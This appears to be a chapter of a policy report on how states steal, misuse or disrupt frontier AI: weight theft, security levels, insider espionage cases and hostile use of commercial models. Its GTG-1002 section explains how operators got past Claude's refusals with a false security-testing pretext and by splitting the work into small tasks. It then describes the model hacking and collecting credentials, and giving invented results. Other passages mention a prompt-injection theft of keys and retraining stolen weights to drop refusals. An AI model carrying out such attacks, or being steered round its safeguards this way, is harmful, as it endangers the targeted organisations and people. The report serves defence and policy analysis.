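A stolen copy has every ability of the original, including ones that a distiller would not think to ask about. A thief can also take an unreleased model. He runs the copy on his own computers, so the developer can't see his requests or cut off his access, and he can retrain the model to stop refusing harmful requests. He can also calculate exact gradients, which help him design inputs that fool the original.

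A thief avoids the large cost of training a model but still has to pay to run it. In their 2024 study for RAND, Nevo and colleagues cite a reported cost of nearly $200 million to train Google's Gemini Ultra, and an estimate of less than half a cent for every thousand tokens a model processes. At half a cent, $200 million would pay for 40 trillion tokens. The thief also needs the model's architecture, which is how its parts fit together. Nevo and colleagues consider the architecture harder to protect than the weights because an engineer can memorize it, and they think a thief might be able to infer it from the weights.

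A thief with only the weights can use and adapt the model but may struggle to build the next one, because the weights don't reveal how the developer made them. RAND researchers found in 2026 that this know-how is spread across source code, documents, messages, experimental systems and people's memories, and they listed 44 ways to steal it. The thief also needs chips to run the model. A few racks might be enough for a team of hackers, but serving a whole country would take large data centres. The stolen copy also doesn't improve when the developer releases a better version.

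How much these gaps matter depends on what the state wants. A military hacking unit that needs a good tool for the next year may be satisfied with the weights, but a government that wants its own AI industry might gain more from the know-how.

### RAND's security levels

Nevo and colleagues sort 38 ways to steal a model's weights into nine groups. They range from guessing a password to bribing an employee to seizing the building by military force. Some use cheap equipment, such as a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full control of a computer.

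The RAND team used 32 expert interviews to rate how feasible each route is for each class of attacker. The team generally assumed that the victim is an average technology company with basic protection, so the ratings probably overstate an attacker's chances against a company that has invested heavily in security. By these ratings, eight of the routes are probably feasible only for state services. The experts broadly agreed that insiders are a serious risk. They also agreed fairly well about what amateurs and criminals can do, but much less about what the strongest states can do.

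Each of RAND's five security levels includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Security level | Meant to stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, regular software updates, a record of who opens sensitive files |
| 2 | Professionals looking for an easy target | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Few people with access, software that makes the weights hard to copy, two independent layers of defence |
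| 4 | Leading state services on a standard operation | Isolated storage, hardware that limits how fast data can leave, no personal devices nearby |
| 5 | The strongest states on a top-priority operation | Completely isolated networks for training and research |

From level 3 up, the defender has to assume that the attacker may already be inside. An administrator with a grudge could still copy the weights at level 2, but at level 3 he would have to work with them through restricted software and get a colleague's approval for sensitive actions.

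Nevo and colleagues offer their lists as rough guidance, not as a compliance standard, and nobody inspects companies to assign them a level. Two companies could therefore both claim level 3 and have quite different protection.

### Where the companies stand

No leading company appears to publish a current RAND level for its own systems. The speaker in *Security*, a talk from the research organisation FAR.AI on protecting data centres and weights, also says this information is not public. The speaker adds that researchers sometimes still keep weights on their own machines and laptops, although companies are moving away from this. A company that lets researchers store weights this way falls short of level 2.

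When Anthropic strengthened its security in May 2025, it aimed the new measures at criminal groups and ordinary insiders, and did not claim to stop the most sophisticated state attackers. That is close to RAND's level 3, but the statement is old and Anthropic may have improved its protection since. Google's safety framework recommends RAND levels for models with particular dangerous abilities, but this is not evidence that Google has reached those levels.

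The companies' part in planning for level 5 also suggests that the leading ones haven't reached it. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, thank OpenAI's security chief and a deputy security chief at Anthropic for contributing to a first draft of what level 5 would require, though they note that contributors don't necessarily endorse all of it. Thiergart and colleagues work for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that wants AI companies to be able to reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029. Its plan would allow a company to switch to level 5 within six months of deciding to.

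### The draft standard for level 5

In the March 2026 draft, a company keeps its most sensitive models in "weight enclaves", each inside a single building. Only tested and cryptographically signed code can run there. The enclaves belong to a larger research network that is not connected to the internet. Double doors at the entrances stop anyone from slipping in behind an employee, and shielding keeps spies from picking up the equipment's faint radio signals. Data sent between sites passes through two encryption devices from different suppliers, in case one has a flaw.

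Thiergart and colleagues began with the measures that take years, mainly buildings and chips. Nvidia's current Blackwell chips depend partly on the host computer's processor to keep a model's data private, and commercial designs generally don't protect against an attacker who can physically tamper with the chip. A company that wants more secure chips in 2029 has to persuade the manufacturer to start designing them now.

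A model on a network without internet access can't serve the public, so a model that millions of people use would have to stay outside that network, where it would be easier to steal. Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind a company whose AI does nearly all of its research, so that the model is worth more inside the company than as a product. The company's most advanced research model would be safer on the isolated network, and it is probably the one a rival state would most want.

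Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help, or whether encryption can protect long-distance links against the strongest states. They also say current methods can't reliably detect data poisoned by a sophisticated attacker. No company appears to have built a complete facility to test their draft plan.

### Slowing the files down

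RAND's level 4 and the level 5 draft both include a hardware limit on how fast data can leave the place where a company keeps its weights. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had introduced a preliminary limit on outbound data. The idea relies on the size of the weights:

time to steal = size of the weights / outbound rate

A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte (10¹² bytes). A thief copying it at one gigabyte (10⁹ bytes) a second would finish in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes, which might be before anyone has responded to the first alarm. At one megabyte (10⁶ bytes) a second, the same theft would take a million seconds, or about 11.6 days.

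The limit barely restricts a company that uses the model for text. A token takes up about four bytes, so one megabyte a second can carry 250,000 tokens a second, enough for 5,000 people to receive 50 tokens a second each. Training a model across several sites is harder under the limit because the sites have to exchange huge amounts of data. Thiergart and colleagues would require companies to move any data above the limit on encrypted physical media, and they accept that this might rule out such training.

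A thief can cut the transfer to about 5.8 days by compressing each weight from eight bits to four, which loses a little quality. If he can also take different parts of the model from four sites at once, he needs less than a day and a half. But traffic at the full limit for days is conspicuous. If he uses only 1% of the capacity to stay hidden, copying the uncompressed terabyte takes more than three years, by which time the model will be badly out of date.

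The limit would have to be very low to prevent theft after other security measures failed, which is what Thiergart and colleagues say it would do. Even at one megabyte a second, the theft would take only 11.6 days, a short wait for a service that plans operations over years, so somebody has to watch the traffic. The limit also doesn't stop an employee from walking out with a drive, and it does very little to protect know-how, because a one-megabyte file of source code would get out in a second.

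### Linwei Ding and Google's documents

Ding, a Chinese national, joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Prosecutors said he began stealing confidential files three years later, while a Chinese technology start-up was courting him, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He took thousands of pages, including material about the hardware and software that Google's data centres use to train large models. Some of the files allegedly contained chip designs. Such documents could help a competitor build better computers for training, but wouldn't let it run a Google model.

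In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. For the espionage counts, prosecutors had to prove that he intended his conduct to benefit the Chinese government or knew that it would. On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out all seven espionage counts for insufficient evidence but upheld the theft counts. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that he called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

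A court has since sentenced Ding to prison (Marketplace, *AI labs are becoming espionage targets*, 2026), and he is appealing his conviction (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). In October the United States imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*, 2026). The government can impose sanctions on weaker evidence than a criminal court requires, so the sanctions don't undo the judge's ruling. As the case stands, Ding stole from Google to benefit Chinese companies, and no court has found that the Chinese state was behind it.

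### The device behind the television

A criminal complaint alleges that Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi national who had worked as an engineer at OpenAI since July 2025, hid an audio recorder in an executive meeting room in San Francisco. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), staff found the device around 30 September 2026, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television. OpenAI determined that someone had installed it about two days earlier and that its contents were encrypted. Executives used the room to discuss research, product plans and dealings with government. Security cameras had recorded Alfozan near the room several times, although he was not authorized to use it.

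The complaint, as reported in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Charged Over Alleged Hidden Recording Device* (2026), alleges that Alfozan entered the room on 5 October and appeared to look behind the television. The same day, security staff opened a bag he had left in another room and found his wallet, his identity card and a second, similar recorder. The complaint also cites questions he asked a chatbot about building a recording device. The FBI arrested him on 9 October, and OpenAI dismissed him.

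Prosecutors then described Alfozan's Saudi contacts in a memo asking the court to keep him in jail. ABC News' *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (2026) reports that he had exchanged frequent messages with a member of the Saudi royal family, who wanted him to join a new AI initiative in Saudi Arabia and wrote in May that the country needed him more than the United States did. Alfozan replied "100", which prosecutors read as agreement. He allegedly said he would not leave OpenAI until his shares vested. He also had a one-way ticket to Saudi Arabia for 12 October, the start of his parental leave, and a note called "Riyadh tasks" about finding a home there and a job for his wife.

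Prosecutors also said the Saudi consulate had offered to work with a bail company to help fund the engineer's release, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Accused of Bugging Executive Conference Room Ordered Held Pending Trial* (2026). They alleged that a Saudi military official had booked a flight out of the country for the engineer's wife and son after the arrest. The defence answered that the official was the wife's brother-in-law, and that she had left because of a visa problem and planned to return.

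Alfozan pleaded not guilty on 6 November to one count of intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. On 24 November a judge who had earlier kept him in custody agreed to release him on a $1 million bond. 凤凰网's *交100万美元保释金，戴电子脚镣！OpenAI窃听案嫌犯获释* (2026), a Chinese news report, says he must wear an ankle monitor and await trial at home in northern California. The trial is due to start in January 2027.

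In a motion for release, the former OpenAI engineer's lawyer said prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or acting as a Saudi agent. Prosecutors replied that the defence was wrong to assume their investigation was over. The judge granted bail, citing insufficient evidence of spying for Saudi Arabia, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*.

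The messages and the ticket would fit either an engineer who planned to take a job at home or one who was working for his government. They don't explain why anyone would hide a recorder in that room, though the trial may. OpenAI said after the arrest that it had "no indications" that Alfozan had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data. That was the company's own early finding, made while the FBI was still investigating, but it is consistent with the alleged method, because a recorder behind a television can pick up plans and know-how but not a terabyte of weights.

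Whatever the verdict, the case is a reason for companies to consider risks from countries other than China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, the ones that American intelligence agencies name as cyber threats. Countries on good terms with Washington also want their own AI industries.

### Fake applicants and fake colleagues

Anthropic has warned investors about a different kind of insider. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* that the company, in its filing for a stock-market listing, says it has been "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities" and expects this to continue. Anthropic is describing attempts that have already happened, though a company's lawyers also have good reasons to list every conceivable risk in such a filing. The quoted passage names no country, but North Korea is an obvious suspect because it has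 a record of placing IT workers abroad.

Some spies impersonate insiders instead of applying for jobs. The security company Proofpoint found that a group it calls TA419 had posed as well-known people in American AI policy to try to get into experts' email accounts. In *Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says*, Stan (2026) reports that the hackers wrote to a think-tank analyst in February as a senior Anthropic employee, asking for comments on the military use of Claude. From July they used the names of two former US officials to invite experts to join an invented policy panel or help with a Senate report. In later messages, they sent malicious files or tried to obtain passwords.

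Proofpoint linked the group to China based on its malware, servers and choice of targets. China has repeatedly denied American hacking allegations. The hackers approached fewer than ten people, and Proofpoint concluded that they wanted to learn how the United States makes AI policy, not to obtain the technology. The campaign is therefore not evidence that they tried to steal model weights. But the same trick could work on an engineer who gets a plausible message that seems to come from a colleague.

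News reports have listed a matter involving the chip designer Nvidia alongside the Google and OpenAI cases, but without a finding by a court or an agency, those reports don't make it a documented case of theft.

### Has a state already stolen one?

No state theft of frontier model weights appears to be publicly known, although the NSA said in December 2026 that foreign services were targeting AI companies' models.

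Top models have leaked in other ways. Nevo and colleagues counted at least one such leak, and arguably two, by 2024. In 2023 someone posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA online after Meta had shared them with approved researchers. In early 2024 the French company Mistral confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked one of its models. In both cases the developer had given copies to outsiders, so nobody needed to break into a data centre. The companies could not get the files back once they were online.

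It is only mildly reassuring that no state theft is known. Several national security experts told Nevo and colleagues that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. A thief who keeps the stolen model on an isolated network leaves little for anyone to notice, and a company that discovers the theft has commercial reasons to keep quiet.

The distillation campaigns are some evidence that no one has stolen a frontier model and shared it widely. A Chinese company with Claude's weights would not need to send Anthropic millions of questions through thousands of fake accounts. But an intelligence service might have stolen a model and kept it for its own hackers, without telling Alibaba or DeepSeek.

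### Do the defences against insiders work?

AI companies have started to look more like defence contractors. Constantin, summarising a Financial Times report, describes turnstiles and "tented spaces" in OpenAI's offices, and says even senior vice-presidents at Meta need approval to visit the building where its superintelligence researchers work. Marketplace quotes Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, as saying that AI companies still lack the security and oversight of defence contractors, and that some may not want them.

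**Vetting** is most useful against applicants with false identities, because a careful employer can check documents, call former colleagues and meet the person. It is weaker against someone who is honest when he is hired. Ding began stealing three years after he joined Google, so a check when he was hired in 2019 would probably have found nothing. Companies can repeat the checks, but they can't search government intelligence files or compel a foreign bank to answer. Thiergart and colleagues propose five tiers of vetting, with interviews of the employee and his references at the top, and call it the closest private companies can get to government clearance. They doubt it will be enough for level 5.

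**Compartments** limit what one disloyal person can reach. They work well for weights, because most employees can use a model without needing a copy of the files. Know-how is harder to divide, because researchers make progress partly by telling one another what they have tried. A company that stops them from talking may lose more to slower research than it would have lost to spies. Compartments also work only if the company enforces its access limits. Alfozan had no authority to enter the executive meeting room, but he allegedly got in.

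**Monitoring** can catch people whom vetting missed, but many of the warning signs look like ordinary work. Prosecutors say Alfozan asked an office tool about meeting rooms and calendars, as any employee might. According to the 2024 indictment, Ding copied text from Google's files into a notes program on his work laptop and uploaded the result to a personal account. None of these steps would necessarily have stood out on its own.

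Monitoring employees also produces false alarms. Suppose five of a company's 5,000 employees are working for a foreign service, and a monitoring system flags four of them along with 1% of everyone else. Investigators then have to examine about 54 people, of whom 50 are innocent. That is manageable if they do it quietly and with an open mind. If the company treats every flag as an accusation, honest employees may stop reporting mistakes or strange approaches from outsiders, and the company would lose one of its best sources of warnings.

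**Hiring from intelligence services** gives companies people who know how foreign services recruit. OpenAI has hired from the CIA, and a former FBI officer with nearly 24 years' service runs its corporate security. Paul Nakasone, the former NSA director, sits on its board. Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs that involve watching its own staff, and its national security advisory council includes a former deputy director of the CIA. These people lose their legal powers when they leave government, so they can't tap a suspect's phone or trace payments abroad. Their presence may also make it harder to persuade foreign customers that the companies are independent of the US government.

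The compartments around the weights are probably the strongest of these defences, because they don't depend on identifying who is disloyal. A rule that two people must approve every copy stops a lone thief whatever his motive, but not two people working together or a state that can break the software enforcing the rule.

### Suspicion by nationality

Ding is Chinese and Alfozan is Saudi, so some managers may decide to watch employees from those countries more closely or avoid hiring them. Critics object that this punishes thousands of honest people for what a few have done. They also warn that it drives away talent, since many of the researchers who built America's AI industry were born abroad, a large number of them in China. Researchers who leave because they feel like suspects can legally take their know-how to China.

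The United States tried something similar in 2018, when the Justice Department began its China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage that led to several failed prosecutions of academics. The department ended the initiative in 2022, acknowledging that it had created a perception of bias. When Yu Xie and colleagues later surveyed scientists of Chinese descent at American universities, most of those who replied said they had thought about leaving the country.

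The companies do not answer this objection directly in the statements Constantin quotes. OpenAI says it treats the protection of its technology, data and people as "a matter of national importance". Anthropic says it uses strict personnel vetting, access controls and monitoring for insider risk. Neither mentions nationality, and both imply that they look at what people can access and what they do. But the statements are too general for outsiders to tell whether a Chinese engineer goes through the same checks as an American one.

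Nationality has some bearing on the risk. China's intelligence law requires its citizens to help the state, and a government can threaten an employee's relatives who still live in his home country. An employee under this kind of pressure may be a victim before he does any harm, so a company gains more by giving him a safe way to report it than by treating him as a suspect.

Nationality is a poor filter, though. If one of a company's 1,000 employees from a certain country is a spy, excluding all of them also removes 999 honest workers. The filter also misses an American who sells secrets because he is in debt, and an applicant with a false identity will claim a nationality that nobody suspects.

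## How do hostile states use American AI models against allied targets?

Foreign intelligence services can usually pay for access to a frontier model if they can't steal one. Their officers or contractors open accounts under false identities and get the model to help by hiding what the work is for. American AI companies have caught groups linked to Russia, Iran and China using their models to break into government email, track US warships and write software for planning attacks on Taiwan's air defences. In most of these cases, the model saved the group labour but did not give it a method new to defenders. The companies can't say how many such customers they have missed.

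### Getting an account and getting help

Hostile users first need access to a model. Anthropic and OpenAI don't offer theirs in Russia, China or Iran, so these users may connect through a rented server in another country or register with a foreign phone number. They can also use resellers or stolen access keys, as in the distillation campaigns. Anthropic points out that an attacker with a stolen key can resell it, bill computing to the victim, and make hostile requests look like the victim's own.

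He then has to get past the model's training to refuse harmful requests. This is often possible because a bank's security staff and a spy may both ask a model to look for weak points in the bank's website, and the request doesn't prove who has the bank's permission. Hostile customers therefore invent an innocent purpose or divide a job into pieces that look harmless on their own. According to Anthropic, Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from one Iranian user, but the company's safeguards worked less consistently once he split the work across smaller sessions.

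### The GTG-1002 campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known case. The company detected the operation in mid-September 2025 and attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. It used software it had built to break an attack into small tasks and hand them to several copies of Claude Code.

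Human operators chose a target and told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. Claude then mapped the target's computers and services, often working on several targets at once. When it found a likely flaw, it wrote code to exploit the flaw and wrote a report for the operators, who decided whether to go ahead.

Once inside a network, Claude collected login details, tried them on other machines and identified which accounts had the highest privileges. At one technology company, it searched databases and sorted the results by intelligence value, and the operator then decided what to take. Claude also kept notes throughout so that another operator could take over. Anthropic has evidence that the group later passed its access to other teams.

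Anthropic estimates that AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one of its two examples, Claude spent 1 to 4 hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while the operator spent 2 to 10 minutes. In the other, Claude spent 2 to 6 hours taking data from a database, while the operator spent 5 to 20 minutes. The operator therefore contributed about 1 to 14% of the time in these examples.

But Anthropic doesn't define what it counted to reach its estimate. The machine's share would be larger if Anthropic counted commands than if it counted important decisions. Ordinary scanning programs were already sending thousands of commands without a person typing each one, while humans chose the targets, approved the break-ins and decided what to steal.

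Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions. If that means five, about one attempt in six worked. That might satisfy a spy service, because Anthropic says the group got into major technology companies and government agencies.

Claude also gave its operators false results, including passwords that didn't work and supposedly important discoveries that were publicly available information. The operators had to check everything, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

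At the peak of the group's activity, Claude was carrying out several operations a second, faster than any person could direct them. This rapid, sustained activity eventually triggered Anthropic's detection systems. Over the next ten days, the company banned accounts as it found them, notified victims where it thought this appropriate, and worked with the authorities.

### What the critics said

Security researchers objected mainly that Anthropic published no technical indicators, which are the internet addresses, domain names and file fingerprints that an intruder leaves behind. With them, a bank could search its records for signs of the same group, and other investigators could test the attribution to China. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, was among those who criticised the omission.

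Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, doubted that a model would comply so readily with hackers' requests when other users got refusals and errors. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of frightening people so that governments would regulate open models out of existence. Critics also noted that the hackers relied on common open-source hacking tools.

The complaint about indicators is the strongest of these. China rejects accusations of this kind, and outsiders had no evidence to judge between its denials and Anthropic's account. The use of common tools is a weaker objection, because an attack that needs only free software and a subscription is easier for others to copy. Anthropic does have a commercial motive, but a company that only wanted to advertise its model would probably not have disclosed that the model invented findings.

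MITRE has since added the campaign to its catalogue of attacks on ordinary networks. It calls the group a "likely China nexus espionage actor", which is more cautious than "state-sponsored". The entry appears to rest mainly on Anthropic's account, so it doesn't independently confirm the attribution.

Anthropic's September 2026 report is easier to check. Martin (2026), in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, notes that it includes indicators and in-depth analysis, unlike similar reporting from OpenAI. Microsoft's findings also support the report's most important case. In July 2026, Microsoft described the same method of hacking hotel guests and linked the activity to a branch of Midnight Blizzard, a group that Western intelligence agencies attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR.

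### Russia, Iran and China in the 2026 report

The report covers December 2025 to August 2026. The hostile groups used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no misuse of its stronger Fable and Mythos models, except in one copying case. The table lists the cases most clearly relevant to the United States, its allies and its partners.

| Country | What the group used Claude for | Target | State involvement, according to Anthropic |
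|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | Hacking email, phones and hotel Wi-Fi | More than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe | Consistent with Midnight Blizzard |
| Russia | Software for a swarm of attack drones | Ukraine | Probably freelancers, who claimed state funding |
| Russia | Buying goods with military uses through third countries | European export controls | A Moscow design bureau, probably serving government and defence customers |
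| Iran | Handbooks for targeting ships | US naval forces | "Iran-nexus"; the same account built software for state systems |
| Iran | Profiling people and disguising malware | Hundreds of people in Israel and the Jewish diaspora | "Iran-nexus"; no agency named |
| China | Hacking, and finding flaws in security products | About 50 organisations, including foreign governments | Operators included two undergraduates; no agency named |
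| China | Software for jamming radar and suppressing air defences | Taiwan, and Patriot and THAAD-type systems | Linked to research bodies, including a military academy |
| China | Specification for an anti-torpedo system | Compared with US Navy systems | Probably tied to a defence manufacturer |
| China | Monitoring dissidents | People at home and abroad, including a march in Vancouver | Linked to local police and state security offices |

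The Russian hackers broke into at least three companies that run Wi-Fi for hotels. They redirected guests to their own servers, which offered malware disguised as something useful. They were especially interested in Ukrainian officials and drone makers. They stole the complete development software for one drone's vision system and used Claude to work out its parts, its suppliers and the details of an unannounced product. An army might fool this kind of system with the camouflage described earlier, and detailed knowledge of the system would make that easier.

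The Iranian naval handbooks drew on public information, including a list of American personnel taken from the captions of military photographs, the identifiers that ships and aircraft broadcast, and known flaws in shipboard satellite terminals. Anyone could have collected this material by hand, but the model made it quicker to assemble and keep up to date. Anthropic doesn't report that Iran used the handbooks in an attack.

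The Chinese air-defence software ranked targets by value and vulnerability and assigned jamming aircraft to them. Partway through the project, the developer changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan, including a command bunker, Patriot batteries and major air bases. This is good evidence that he was interested in Taiwanese targets. Whether the software would work in a war depends on how well it models real radars, and the report doesn't establish that.

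Two of the weapons projects reached the hardware stage. The Russian drone team loaded its code onto circuit boards and designed the drones to choose targets, including people, and detonate without a human decision. A team in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software and test-fired a rocket. The test apparently failed, because the team asked Claude within hours what had gone wrong. Iran backs the Houthi movement, which controls most of northern Yemen, but Anthropic does not link the team to Iran or the Houthis.

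State involvement varies widely. The hackers linked to Midnight Blizzard and the Chinese police and security offices look state-run. Anthropic concluded that the Russian drone team was not a state entity, and it couldn't verify the team's claims of defence ministry funding.

The Chinese undergraduates are harder to link to a state. Anthropic calls their work espionage, and their automated tools probed foreign governments. But Anthropic also says they focused their manual break-ins on victims inside China, which would be odd for an intelligence service spying abroad. One of them was interviewing for a hacking job at a Chinese security company, so they may have been building a reputation, perhaps while also working for somebody else.

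### What other companies have found

OpenAI's recent reports are mostly about propaganda. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) described accounts that promoted a supposed institute in Israel, with copied academic work and a "sovereignty" index favorable to Russia. The campaign seems to have reached few people.

In October, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described a more successful Russian campaign in Latin America. The operators used a false identity to run a research centre that claimed to study the region's Indian diaspora. They hired local staff who apparently did not know they were working for Russians (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). Much of what the centre published was the staff's own research. The campaign's main aim was to damage Ukraine's reputation.

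OpenAI rated the campaign's impact at category five on a six-category scale, its highest rating for any operation it has disrupted. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that the operators used ChatGPT mainly to write internal reports to an unknown superior. Some of the campaign's reported successes were the operators' own claims, which they had reason to exaggerate to their superior. OpenAI's report also covers an Iranian operation that placed almost 100 articles under invented journalists' names.

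Anthropic found that most influence operations in its own cases drew little or no genuine audience. The exceptions were generally backed by broadcasters. For instance, staff at Russian state media used Claude to write headlines and scripts for outlets that people already followed.

Google and Microsoft write more about hacking. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported in November 2026 that attackers were increasingly moving from simple prompts to autonomous systems of several agents. This matches what Anthropic has seen since GTG-1002. In September, Google had warned that AI was giving attackers with fewer resources the reach of a state (Townsend, 2026, *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*).

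Microsoft supplies email, cloud services and operating systems to many of the victims, so it can see attacks whichever model the attacker used. In its report on the year to June 2026, the company says AI has compressed the security cycle "from days to minutes" (Microsoft, 2026). It also warns that attackers have gained the advantage over defenders by using AI for speed and scale (Coker, 2026). Microsoft sells AI security products, but its claim about speed is consistent with Anthropic's cases. In one, criminals using Claude went from a single stolen login token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

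### What the reports can't show

An AI company can report only the misuse it catches. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for breaking its rules on hacking between March 2025 and March 2026, or about 16 a week. That number could be low because few hackers use Claude or because Anthropic doesn't notice many of those who do. Martin notes that the September report gives no broader figures on the scale of misuse.

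In principle, two companies could estimate the missing cases together by using a method that biologists use to count animals:

total ≈ (groups found by A × groups found by B) / groups found by both

Suppose one company had found 40 hostile groups and another 30, with 12 on both lists. The estimate would be 40 × 30 / 12 = 100 groups, of which the companies had found 58 between them. The method works only if the companies search independently, and they don't. For example, OpenAI tipped off Anthropic about a Kenyan propaganda operation. Such tips increase the overlap, which makes the estimate too low.

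The companies also use different names for the same hackers. Midnight Blizzard is also called APT29, Cozy Bear and BlueBravo, and Anthropic calls the group it caught GTG-20006. Anyone making a count across companies would first have to match the names.

A model's owner also can't follow an operation once the work leaves its platform. It may see a hacker write a phishing email but not know whether anyone opened it. It also can't observe what the hacker would have achieved without AI, so statements about how much the model helped are informed guesses. Attribution may also be getting harder. Anthropic says technical sophistication no longer reliably shows who is behind an attack, because a lone activist can now run a campaign that used to require a team.

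Companies' decisions about what to publish also bias the record. Anthropic reports its cases in detail, so Claude appears in more headlines than a model whose owner looks less carefully or says nothing. The number of published cases therefore doesn't show which models are most dangerous. Martin reports that David Agranovich, a former US national security official who now works at Google, warned that companies would stop sharing such findings if governments didn't encourage or require it.

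### Detecting hostile customers

AI companies look for hostile customers by examining the content of requests and patterns of use. A classifier, a smaller model that sorts requests by risk, can block some requests as they arrive. Investigators can then link accounts with shared features, as they do with suspected distillers. This matters because a job split across 20 sessions may look suspicious only when someone reads the sessions together.

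Identity checks help when a request could be innocent or hostile depending on who sends it. A company could ask customers who want help with hacking tasks to prove who they are and which systems they have permission to test. This would stop a spy with an invented security firm more easily than one using a real firm's stolen key. One activist who attacked European political parties ran his campaign for a month on stolen keys, and his software mixed his requests with the key owners' normal traffic.

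Users can easily get round country bans with a virtual private network (VPN), which hides their location. The bans still have some value because they make access harder for attackers and give the company a simple reason to close an account. For example, Anthropic couldn't identify the organisation behind the Chinese anti-torpedo project, but it could ban the user for being in an unsupported region as well as for designing weapons.

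Sharing indicators allows one company's discovery to protect others, but some indicators soon go out of date. The Russian hackers set up AI agents to check whether security products detected their malware. When one did, the agents rewrote the malware until the product no longer detected it. Each rewritten file has a new fingerprint, so a published list of fingerprints may not stay useful for long. Indicators that are harder to change, such as an unfamiliar device registered to an official's email account, stay useful longer.

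An AI company can ban a user without disabling what that user has already built. A consultant used Claude to build a phone-surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service. The system ran on the service's own computers with a local model. Anthropic banned the consultant but acknowledged that the ban had no effect on the finished system.

### Restricted release

A developer can also decide not to sell a model to the public. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview because of a leap in the model's hacking ability. It gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could secure their software. The research group Epoch AI judged in June that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, but its practical advantage in finding them was unclear.

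The programme's value depends on how quickly defenders use the head start to fix flaws. Suppose attackers get an equally capable model seven months later. If software makers need two months to find and repair a flaw, and some customers need another six to install the repair, those customers will be exposed for a month. Restricted release helps organisations that update quickly more than it helps a hospital or an army that runs old software.

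In June, Anthropic began selling a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the general public, with safeguards that send some requests to a weaker model. The September report describes no hacking with Fable or Mythos, which is encouraging, but it covers less than three months of Fable's general release.

Every organisation with early access to a model is another place to break in. Anthropic says some groups try to reach restricted models through AI vendors, outside evaluators and trusted-access programmes. A Russian-speaking criminal who said he wanted to use an unreleased Claude model attacked about 30 AI companies in four days. He had already stolen keys from one vendor by planting instructions for its automated testing system, a form of prompt injection. He never got access to the model, and nothing suggests he worked for a state, but an intelligence service could try the same route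 more patiently.

### Do bans just push attackers to open-weight models?

Some people argue that bans are pointless because a banned group can download an open-weight model, which nobody can switch off. Some evidence supports this. When Claude refused requests connected with virus research at a military institute, the platform carrying them sent similar requests to a competitor's more permissive model. Basu (2026), in *Anthropic report*, calls this a reminder that one company's safety rules "only go so far". After Anthropic banned the platform's accounts, its operator was back within days. The competitor's model may not have been open-weight, but a group willing to switch models once could later switch to one that is.

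Other cases suggest that attackers don't regard the alternatives as equally good. The developer of the Chinese air-defence software ran a model on his own network but still used Claude through 12 versions of the project. Russian, Chinese and Iranian users have gone to considerable trouble to get accounts that people in their countries aren't allowed to have. Anthropic's classifiers restricted a bird-flu researcher's most worrying work to its weakest models, and he kept using them for weeks. Anthropic estimates that those models gave him mainly clerical help. He may also have used other companies' models, which Anthropic couldn't have seen him do.

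Banning a spy can also make him harder to monitor. If he switches to a model on his own computers, the company has no account to investigate, and the authorities lose a possible warning about his targets. It may sometimes be worth watching a hostile customer before closing his account, if he can't do serious harm in the meantime.

The effect of a ban depends mainly on the task. Older open-weight models are good enough to translate messages or write phishing emails, so a banned group loses little by switching to one. Finding new flaws in well-defended software is harder, and a group that loses access to the best models may have to wait months for an open-weight model that is equally good at it.

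## Could an adversary disable the data centres that allied AI depends on?

An adversary that can't copy a frontier model or open an account to use it may still be able to disable it by attacking the data centres it runs on. In 2026 Iran disabled several of Amazon's Gulf data centres for most of a year, although most customers there restarted their work in other countries. Tampering with chips or power equipment could do similar damage without a missile, but there is much less public evidence that anyone has done this to a data centre.

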